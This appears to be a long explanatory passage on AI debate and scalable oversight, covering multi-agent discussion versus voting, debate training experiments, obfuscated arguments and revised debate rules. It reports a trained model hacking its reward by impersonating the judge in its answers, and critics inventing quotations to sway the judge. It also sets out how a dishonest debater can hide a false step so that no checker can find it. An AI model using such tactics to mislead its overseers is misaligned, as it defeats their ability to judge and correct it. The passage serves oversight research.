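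*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with collaboration on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers paired different models and kept only questions that exactly one of the two had answered correctly. In debates, both models had to defend their original answers. In the collaborative version, they looked for exactly where they disagreed and could change their minds. A weaker model gave the final answer.

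| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Stronger model alone | 64.6% |

Debate scored well above the judge alone, but choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%. Always following the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, and debate beat that in only two of the twelve combinations of questions, debaters and judge, while collaborative discussion did so in five. On one set of graduate-level science questions, collaborative discussion scored 77.2%, compared with 65.4% for the stronger model.

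On those questions, the overseer got more answers right than the strongest model could have alone, so the transmission view is false if it limits the overseer to that model's beliefs. But for each question, one of the two models already had the right answer before the discussion, so the pair may only have worked out which of them was right. To test whether two models can work out an answer that neither has, researchers would need questions that both get wrong alone because each lacks a fact the other knows.

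## Do experiments show models answering correctly what they could not answer alone?

Several models that discuss a question usually score higher than one model answering once. But they also make several attempts, so a fair comparison must give the single model the same number. Some experiments let models exchange arguments before answering, without further training. Others train a model through thousands of debates and then test it alone.

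### Three agents and a vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After one or more rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. This differs from the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, because no copy has to defend a competing answer and there is no judge.

Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote gives the right answer if all three are right or exactly two are:

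$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

Voting without any discussion brings the group to 64.8%, so a discussion has to beat that figure, not 60%, to show that talking helped.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, discussion leaves each agent's belief in the right answer unchanged on average. In the paper's model, an agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After hearing a round of answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included.

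Give each of the three agents a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which makes its belief in the right answer 60%. One round can then go four ways:

| Agents who answer correctly | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their chances, average exactly 60%. This makes the agents' belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Some discussions move the agents towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects cancel out. If the three agents answer again and vote after this round, they are right 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than if they had voted before it, because hearing the same answers has made them more likely to be wrong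 together.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears, which is a natural assumption for copies of one model that all hear each other. It also assumes, more questionably, that agents only count answers. An agent that heard a detailed explanation of how vapour from the power plant would freeze on the bridge would treat it as one vote for ice. So the theorem doesn't rule out that good arguments help, but it implies that discussion can't improve answers on average unless agents do something better than counting.

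In practice, the models that Choi and colleagues tested behaved much like vote counters, and the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. The tests used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, which included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday reasoning:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Worst form of discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |
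| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Discussion hurt accuracy most in arithmetic. Qwen got 81.4% of the problems right alone and 99% when the agents voted, but only 67% after five rounds in which every agent heard every other. On medical questions, discussion did slightly better than voting. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best discussion result was 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did no better with discussion than with voting on the two benchmarks tried. All these models are small by current standards, and a model that can follow a difficult argument might gain more from hearing one.

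Voting also has a weakness that these benchmarks hardly test. It picks the right answer only when that answer is already the most common one. If a model mentions the ice on the bridge in 2% of its answers, the warning will lose almost every vote, however many copies take part. For a discussion to reveal an unforeseen harm, a rare correct answer would have to win over a common wrong one. A discussion that matches a vote on questions the model mostly gets right therefore provides little evidence about foresight.

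### Giving better answers more weight

Choi and colleagues also tried giving correct answers an advantage. In one version, an agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the vote. But this version requires knowing the answer already, and it amounts to letting each agent try until it succeeds. Two versions that can be used without knowing the answer favoured the majority's answer. They improved on ordinary discussion but never averaged more than 76.3%, just below a plain vote.

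Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made two other changes. The first was to sample ten answers and start the discussion with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This makes the right answer more likely to be present at the start, but the agents update in the same way, so the martingale result still holds from then on.

Their other change does break it. They trained agents to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take one another's scores into account. If confident answers are right more often, the average belief in the right answer rises. In the example with three agents, suppose every correct answer adds 2 to its weight and every wrong answer still adds 1. The expected belief after one round is about 66% instead of 60%.

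On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 33.5% with a vote and 36.1% with the two changes together, while Llama rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. But Llama reached 35.0% when it was trained only to choose the best answer from a diverse set, without confidence scores, so learning to choose seems to explain nearly all of its gain. On the much broader MMLU test, the full method beat voting by half a point or less, and starting with diverse answers alone lowered both models' scores. The diverse discussions also had ten initial samples, while the vote had only five.

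A different way to break the martingale is for agents to examine the reasoning they hear. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this private critique to the model of Choi and colleagues. If $p_t$ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta}{S + C}.$$

Here $S$ is the total weight of the agent's beliefs before the round, $C$ is the weight the round adds, and $\delta$ measures how much more the agent's own critique favours the right answer than its existing belief did. The agent's belief in the right answer stays the same on average if $\delta$ is zero. If $\delta$ is positive, the belief rises, but each round raises it less because $S$ keeps growing. Over many rounds, the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

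Agents also become more alike as they read the same material, which makes the final vote less useful. By Liu and colleagues' formula, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. These two effects may explain why discussions often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to be a better critic. It solved a maths problem several times, read two of its own solutions, and then tried again. The training rewarded it whenever its final answer matched the known one. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters:

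| Training | Vote among five answers | After one round of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| With self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Discussion scored no higher than a vote after ordinary training, but 4.9 points higher after training with self-debate. This is good evidence that a model can learn to do more with other answers than count them.

It is weaker evidence that discussion is the best use of the effort. The discussion took ten answers per problem, five before the exchange and five after, and scored 88.2% on the MATH500 test. A vote among only four independent answers from the same trained model scored 88.4%. Voting also scored higher on the other three tests, but it used 32 answers per problem there, so a vote among ten would be a fairer comparison.

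### A promising first response

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares Choi and colleagues' theorem with a more favourable theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat voting. The theory treats each response as evidence about a hidden idea, and agents update on that evidence as good statisticians would. Under this theory, discussion helps if at least one agent starts with what Yoa and colleagues call a correct seed, a response that fits the true idea better than any rival.

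The two results are compatible because agents that can recognise a promising response may improve, even though copies that only exchange votes do not tend to. Yoa and colleagues therefore let one agent, the leader, answer alone and consult others only when the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest doubt. On their assumptions, the gain in accuracy is at least the product of three quantities: how often the leader is in doubt, how often a consulted agent then supplies a correct seed, and how much a seed improves the leader's chance of being right. With invented values of 30%, 40% and 25 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 percentage points.

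Discussion needs an initial idea to build on, which seems to support the transmission view, but that idea needn't be a complete answer. One agent's remark that vapour will drift across the road could lead another to think of ice, and a warning about ice would then be new to both.

Average accuracy can't show how often discussion lets models answer questions they couldn't answer alone, because an agent that corrects itself may have copied another agent that was right from the start. A better measure would use only the questions that every agent got wrong at first, and compare discussion with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

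### Training with an opponent

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The experimenters supplied both answers, so the debaters could get better at conveying what was in the story but had no new answer to find.

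In work published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues measured proposal accuracy instead. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family plays both Alice, who solves a competition maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In this setup, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and trained another version with rewards based on the correct answers.

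| Method | Accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge model solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Alice trained on the judge's verdicts, without Bob | 72.6% at its peak |
| Alice trained through debate | 74.7% at its peak |
| Alice trained on verified answers | 77.3% at its peak |

Alice started slightly below the judge's level and ended eight points above it. A model can therefore learn from a judge to solve more problems than the judge can, which would be impossible if the judge could pass on only its own answers. But Alice made most of this progress without an opponent. Adding Bob as the opponent contributed 2.1 points, or 45% of the remaining gap to the model trained on verified answers.

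Bob made more difference after Alice's accuracy peaked. When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. With Bob present, she didn't develop this habit and her accuracy held steady. This helps in practice on questions with no known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

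Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, whereas the discovery view would predict that competition keeps pushing the model towards better answers. Kenton and colleagues let Alice and Bob debate earlier and later versions of each other, and found no clear sign that either was still improving after that point. Better answers were possible, since the same starting model achieved 77.3% with verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues say they don't know why debate didn't reach that level.

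The judge may be part of the reason. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So Bob could learn to recognise errors but still had trouble getting the judge to accept them.

Some of Bob's criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob began to invent quotations. When Alice could reply to him, her accuracy rose nearly to the level she had reached with the ordinary judge and no reply.

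Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that only Alice's first answer matters after training. They would discard Bob, and they don't mind if he lies during training as long as Alice becomes more accurate. Any foresight that Bob encouraged would therefore have to become part of how Alice answers on her own.

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss trained an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters through debates on easier maths problems. The model's proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The proposals may have improved anyway because a correct solution was still the proposer's best chance of winning. But the judge's verdicts would be a poor guide for an overseer who wanted to know whether a particular objection was true.

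It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. Elasky and colleagues found that debate between untrained models helped only when the critic could already tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge. Training might create that advantage. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that stayed fixed while Alice trained worked no better than having no critic. Wu (2026) also reports in *RLAC* that critics trained alongside a model improved the accuracy of its text and code more than fixed critics did. However, Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment that imitated debate training by sampling many arguments and selecting the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic's arguments added little.

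### New ability or more reliable answers?

A model may score higher after training because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. Researchers can begin to distinguish these explanations with pass@$k$, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a test on 20% of its attempts and never solves any in the other half. Training raises the 20% to 80% and changes nothing else. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 40%, which looks like a large gain in ability. But its pass@100, the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts, stays at about 50%, because 100 attempts were already enough to solve every problem it could solve.

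In one of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and then trained her as usual. Her accuracy started much lower but climbed to about the same peak as before. Much of that rise must have come from abandoning the instruction rather than gaining new ability, since she could already solve many of the problems without it. Similarly, the model in the concurrent experiment had scored close to the maximum on its problems until the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Some of its later gain may have come from learning to fit familiar solutions into that limit.

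Repeated sampling by Zhu and colleagues suggests how much a group of models could gain just by choosing well among its own answers. At least one of five ordinary first answers was correct on 79% of questions for Qwen and 74% for Llama. When they selected the five most varied answers out of ten, this rose to 91% and 90%. On MMLU, the largest of their benchmarks, their full procedure gave correct final answers only 77% and 71% of the time. The models had evidently produced many right answers that the group failed to choose, so the group could have done much better without discovering anything new.

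Those figures need some caution because most of the questions were multiple choice, so a varied set of guesses will often include the right option by luck. The increase for Qwen is also surprisingly large. The varied sets contained on average only 0.16 more distinct answers than the ordinary ones, and almost three-quarters of those extra answers would have to be correct to account for the increase.

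Some evidence also suggests that training does more than make a model more reliable. If a model only became more likely to give its most common answer, its accuracy on single attempts would move towards its majority-vote accuracy, which would stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% on single attempts after self-debate training, compared with 52.7% after ordinary training. The difference in its majority-vote average was larger, 65.0% compared with 58.0%. Self-debate training had therefore changed which answer the model gave most often on some problems.

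Even so, the model could have occasionally produced the newly favoured answer before training. To show that it had gained an ability, researchers would have to find problems that it failed in hundreds or thousands of attempts before training and solved regularly afterwards. The tests are also small. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the rise in the model's majority-vote score from 33.0% to 43.4% amounts to about three problems.

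### Ranking research hypotheses

Competition problems have known answers, so progress on them is easy to measure, but they don't test what matters most for foresight, which is finding a true answer that nobody has written down. Systems that propose scientific hypotheses come closer to testing this. Google's AI co-scientist, for example, ranks research hypotheses by simulated debate, and researchers can then test the top-ranked ones in a laboratory. Laboratory experiments are a better check than a model judge because a persuasive but false hypothesis will usually fail them.

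Even a successful test would leave open what the debates contributed. Suppose a system writes 1,000 hypotheses and ranks them through debates, and a laboratory confirms the top one. That hypothesis existed before the first debate, so the debates only selected it. If the system rewrote the hypothesis after an objection, and the laboratory confirmed the rewritten part, the debate may have helped create it. Someone would also have to search the earlier literature, because an apparent discovery may be an idea the model repeated from an obscure paper.

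Researchers could isolate the effect of debate by ranking the same 1,000 hypotheses twice, once through debates and once by having a model score each hypothesis by itself with the same total computation. A laboratory would then test the top ten from each list without knowing which list each hypothesis came from. If the debates also revise hypotheses, the model working alone should have the same chance to revise them.

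## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

Debate depends on refutation being easy. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made, but the debater has to know where the flaw is. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps that neither debater can feasibly locate. Buhl and colleagues consider such arguments the main reason a debate might not reach the answer that a full examination of the argument would give.

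### Debates about physics

This problem arose in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. Barnes and colleagues took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the question debated it before a judge who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. To find attentive judges who weren't physicists, they accepted people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

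At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tactics. They dodged questions, so the researchers made debaters divide their arguments into separate claims and spend each round on one of them. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous terms. For example, "the iceberg" could include the air bubble in one round but not in the next. The researchers then let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which couldn't adapt its answer to what had happened since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could play the copy.

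Another kind of dishonest argument survived these changes. Barnes had come across it when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She knew that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

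A judge might have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, but the researchers wanted judges to rule on one small claim instead of weighing two large arguments. They expected this to work better on subjects the judge doesn't understand. Under their rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

Barnes and Christiano then found that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater starts with a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The claim must also support the wrong answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends this claim in the same way and repeats the process many times. By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough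 false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend. The researchers saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Barnes told the podcast host Filan (2021) that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this in general. They had written a number of such arguments and judged that someone with practice could get good at it. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscation emerged naturally in these debates and suggests that it is a "likely attractor state" in some settings. But a few debates among people looking for weaknesses in the rules are weak evidence of what trained models will do.

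### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Barnes and Christiano describe a case in which both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few wrong steps are enough to invalidate the argument, and it is too long for either debater to find them by any simple search. The honest debater can therefore say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

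A dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. The judge then faces two very similar situations:

| | False conclusion | True conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the long argument | Dishonest debater | Honest debater |
| The opponent's objection | Some step is wrong, but I can't find it | Some step is wrong, but I can't find it |
| Number of wrong steps | A few | None |
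| Usual result of a spot check | The step is correct | The step is correct |

The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the correct argument. But this may not be true, or the honest debater may not know whether it is. Even a debater who does know may know only from long experience, which is hard to turn into an argument.

The judge can't identify the dishonest debater by the length of the argument either, because honest arguments can also be long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. By the end of a branch of the argument, the debaters might disagree only about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. These small differences add up over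 a long argument. If it has 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is 29% when each is 96% likely to be right, and 74% when each is 99% likely.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. Suppose Bob honestly argues that the number has smaller prime factors, and Alice dishonestly argues that it doesn't.

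Bob runs a test, which shows that the number isn't prime. To prove that the test is reliable, he makes two claims:

1. A certain lemma, or preliminary theorem, is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it finds that a number isn't prime.

Alice picks a number $X$ and also makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$.

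She chooses $X$ so that both claims seem equally likely to be true. Bob knows from his test that at least one is false, but not which one. If he could always tell whether the smaller prime was above or below a given number, he could find that prime, and so factor RSA-2048, by halving the range about a thousand times.

Alice can likewise say that one step of Bob's proof must be wrong but that she doesn't know which. However far the debaters divide the two arguments, they reach claims that one of them calls certain and the other calls only very probable. A spot check of Bob's argument always finds a correct claim, and so does a spot check of Alice's, except in the rare case where it finds a factor.

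*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Alice can also divide the range into more pieces. If she splits the possible factors into a million ranges and claims for each one that it contains no prime factor, at most two of her claims are false. Bob then has at most a two-in-a-million chance of picking a false one at random. Each range would also be far too large for anyone to search.

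Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, that is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while his failure to find a factor is only weak evidence for her claims. They found no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics. Even a proof that looks checkable may be wrong, since people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

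### One false claim among 1,024

Formal logic provides a way to hide a flaw as deeply as a debater likes. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. For example, $A$ might state that a certain digit of π, far beyond any that people have calculated, is even. She then makes two claims:

1. $A$
2. $A \Rightarrow F$

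The arrow means "if ... then". In logic, such a claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the digit is even, claim 2 is false, because $A$ is true and $F$ isn't. If the digit is odd, claim 1 is false. So exactly one claim is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing the digit.

To defend claim 1, Alice picks another unsettled statement, $B$, and makes claims 1.1 and 1.2. To defend claim 2, she picks $C$ and makes claims 2.1 and 2.2. Exactly one of these four claims is false:

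| $A$ | Other statement | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | $B$ is true | 1.1: $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| False | $B$ is false | 1.2: $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| True | $C$ is true | 2.1: $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| True | $C$ is false | 2.2: $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

In the second row, for instance, $B \Rightarrow A$ is true because $B$ is false. Claim 1.2 therefore has a true premise and a false conclusion, $A$. If the three statements are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one.

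Alice can repeat this split for as many levels as she likes. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so a single false claim remains at the bottom however many levels there are.

Ten levels give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ claims. If Bob follows one path and guesses at every split, he reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024. If he can instead check 100 of the final claims at random, his chance of finding it is

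$$\frac{100}{1{,}024} \approx 9.8\%.$$

With 20 levels there are more than a million claims, and checking 100 of them finds the false one about once in 10,000 attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than random guessing.

The recipe for physics arguments calls for claims that sound relevant, because a judge would question why a claim about a power plant depended on a digit of π. Estimates can hide an error less conspicuously. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who know the total count for a huge range but can otherwise count exactly only within small pieces of it. If Alice overstates the total slightly, she can divide the excess evenly between the two halves at every split, so neither half looks more suspicious. Suppose she overstates it by 8 and the range has about a million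 pieces. If about 8 of the pieces end up with a wrong count, Bob, guessing at each split, will reach one of them only about 8 times in a million.

### From PSPACE to MA

None of these tricks works against the debaters in the PSPACE theorem, which have unlimited computing power and could factor RSA-2048 or work out the digit of π. Barnes and Christiano never expected real models to have such power. They had hoped to verify arguments of any length by relying on models to have clever ways of representing a problem, but they came to see this hope as too optimistic. They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computation, people can trust essentially only what it can verify with that computation. For debaters that run in polynomial time, the guarantee falls from PSPACE to a class called MA.

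MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, writes a proof $w$ of polynomial length. Arthur has only polynomial time to check it, but he may toss coins to decide what to check. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a checking procedure $V$ such that, for every question $x$:

- if the answer is yes, there is some $w$ for which $\Pr[V(x,w)=1] \geq 2/3$;
- if the answer is no, then $\Pr[V(x,w)=1] \leq 1/3$ for every $w$.

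Here $V(x,w)=1$ means that Arthur accepts the proof. By repeating the check, he can make his chance of error as small as he likes.

MA is therefore NP with a checker who can toss coins, and many complexity theorists suspect that the coins don't let the checker handle any more problems. NP is also the class of problems that Irving and colleagues' judge could handle when one model proposed an answer and nobody replied. In theory, then, if the debaters are limited, the judge loses most of the additional problems that an opponent was supposed to make manageable. Debate could still save people a lot of work, because models can go through arguments that are too long for a human judge. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation available for training.

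Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and its conclusion fails only if at least 50 are wrong. If the conclusion were false, 100 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding a wrong step, compared with 10% if one wrong step were enough to make the conclusion fail. A forecast based on many separate weather records might be robust in this way. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

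### Subquestions the model can't answer

Amplification has the same weakness, even if nobody is dishonest. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer.

For example, a person might try to find out whether RSA-2048 is prime by asking one copy of a model to look for factors below $X$ and another to look above it. Each copy finds nothing and reports that there are no factors, so the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Nobody has lied, and the two ranges cover every possible factor. The overseer may have to unpack the whole tree of subquestions to distinguish it from a sound one. If distillation then trains the model on the wrong answer, later rounds will build on it.

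It would help if the copies admitted their uncertainty, but this creates a different problem. Suppose 1,000 copies each examine one part of the power plant's design, and each is 99.9% sure that its part is harmless. If their errors are independent, the chance that every part is harmless is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

The person at the top would have to report that the plant will probably do some harm, and say the same about almost any plan this complicated.

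### When nobody suspects the conclusion

In the standard problem, both debaters at least know the conclusion is false. Bob knows this from his test for primes, and Barnes knew it from her argument about perpetual motion. When a harm is unforeseen, neither debater has any reason to doubt the conclusion.

Suppose Alice argues that the power plant will do no serious harm and supports this with 1,024 claims about its effects. She and Bob both believe one that is false, that vapour from the cooling towers will disperse before it reaches a road. Alice isn't trying to obscure anything, but her argument has a single flaw that nobody can find, and Bob can't even warn the judge that something must be wrong.

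The judge is then likely to be falsely reassured. Suppose one plan in five has a flaw like this, and Bob has time to check 100 of the 1,024 claims thoroughly enough to recognise a false one. If he finds nothing, the chance that the plan is flawed falls only from 20% to 18%. A judge who thinks debates expose 90% of such flaws would estimate it at about 2%. A longer safety argument could make this worse, because it may impress the judge more while Bob checks a smaller share of it.

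Obfuscation can also cause a false alarm. Bob might argue that the plant's warm water will feed algae in the river, and continue through 20 plausible steps to an epidemic in the nearest town. Alice may know that similar plants have caused no such epidemic, yet be unable to say which step is wrong. The error could even be an honest mistake by Bob. The physics debaters already knew the right answers, but debaters have no known answer against which to check a new prediction.

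Bob could also simply insist that one of Alice's 1,024 claims must be false. If the judge accepts this objection, no long argument for a safe plan can succeed, but otherwise a long argument can get a dangerous plan approved. In prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer to err on the side of safety by rejecting some true arguments along with the false ones.

These problems matter less for a warning that is hard to think of but easy to check. Once Bob mentions the ice, the judge only has to confirm a few facts about the vapour, the wind, the frost and the bridge. A warning that depends on a long simulation of the river is much harder to confirm, and Alice could object that the simulation must contain a mistake somewhere. Showing that a plan has no serious harms is harder still, because one overlooked harm would make that false. Debate between limited models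 may therefore be better at producing new warnings than at showing that none remain.

### Can the honest debater fight back?

One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This would probably work for RSA-2048, where the judge can understand why one task is much harder than the other. But a physicist might be suspicious of an argument only because the approach feels messy after many similar problems. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her if it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable. A judge who is not an expert usually can't tell which arguments are reasonable either.

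The judge also can't just ask whether an argument reflects how the debater reached the conclusion. An honest expert may have used shortcuts that mean nothing to a layperson, and so may have to construct a different argument for the judge. An unforeseen harm poses a more basic obstacle, because nobody has a reason to start the second debate.

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote the other's text and ask for the sentences that support any doubtful passage. A participant replied that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the method can only settle problems in the complexity class MA.

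Writing everything out also gives up debate's main saving. To illustrate the calculation in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If she writes out her own 1,000 and then explains only the one Bob challenges, she writes 2,000. With another level of explanation, the full version has a billion steps, and she writes 3,000. But the shorter version works only if Bob knows which step to challenge, which he doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

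For unforeseen harms, a full written argument is more useful than a debate about whether an argument is suspect, because a checker can read the claim about vapour without first suspecting that anything is wrong with the plan. The checker still has to recognise that the claim is false, though, and even a complete record of Alice's reasoning won't include it if she never thought about the vapour.

Obfuscation may work only in special circumstances. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant observed that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, perhaps in ways that people could recognise. Another participant thought that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. For example, when the task is to find the best of something, Alice may offer the best answer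 she has found so far while knowing that more work might improve it. Bob can then win if he has more computing power, and the judge can see whether the result changes depending on which debater gets more. Factoring is different because the search yields almost nothing until it succeeds. A search for harms could be like either task. More time might gradually reveal worse problems with the plant's cooling water, but the ice on the bridge might go unnoticed until someone considered the vapour and the bridge together.

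## Can better debate rules cope with flaws no debater can find?

Alice wins with an obfuscated argument because the rules require Bob to say which of her steps is wrong. Researchers have since proposed new rules that either make the false step easier to find or let Bob win without knowing where it is. These changes can protect a judge from a false conclusion, but an overseer who wants to hear about the ice on the bridge still needs someone to identify the particular claim that is wrong.

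### Writing out every step

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which stops Alice from resting her case on claims too big to check. It works as follows:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

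If Bob has no objection, Alice's answer stands. With this method, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks the same number of steps however long the argument is. Alice could no longer argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, because she would have to write out a check of more than $10^{300}$ candidates.

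Bob finds the false step by predicting what a careful person would say about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating how well models can predict human judgement.

People also disagree with each other. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves one study out and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

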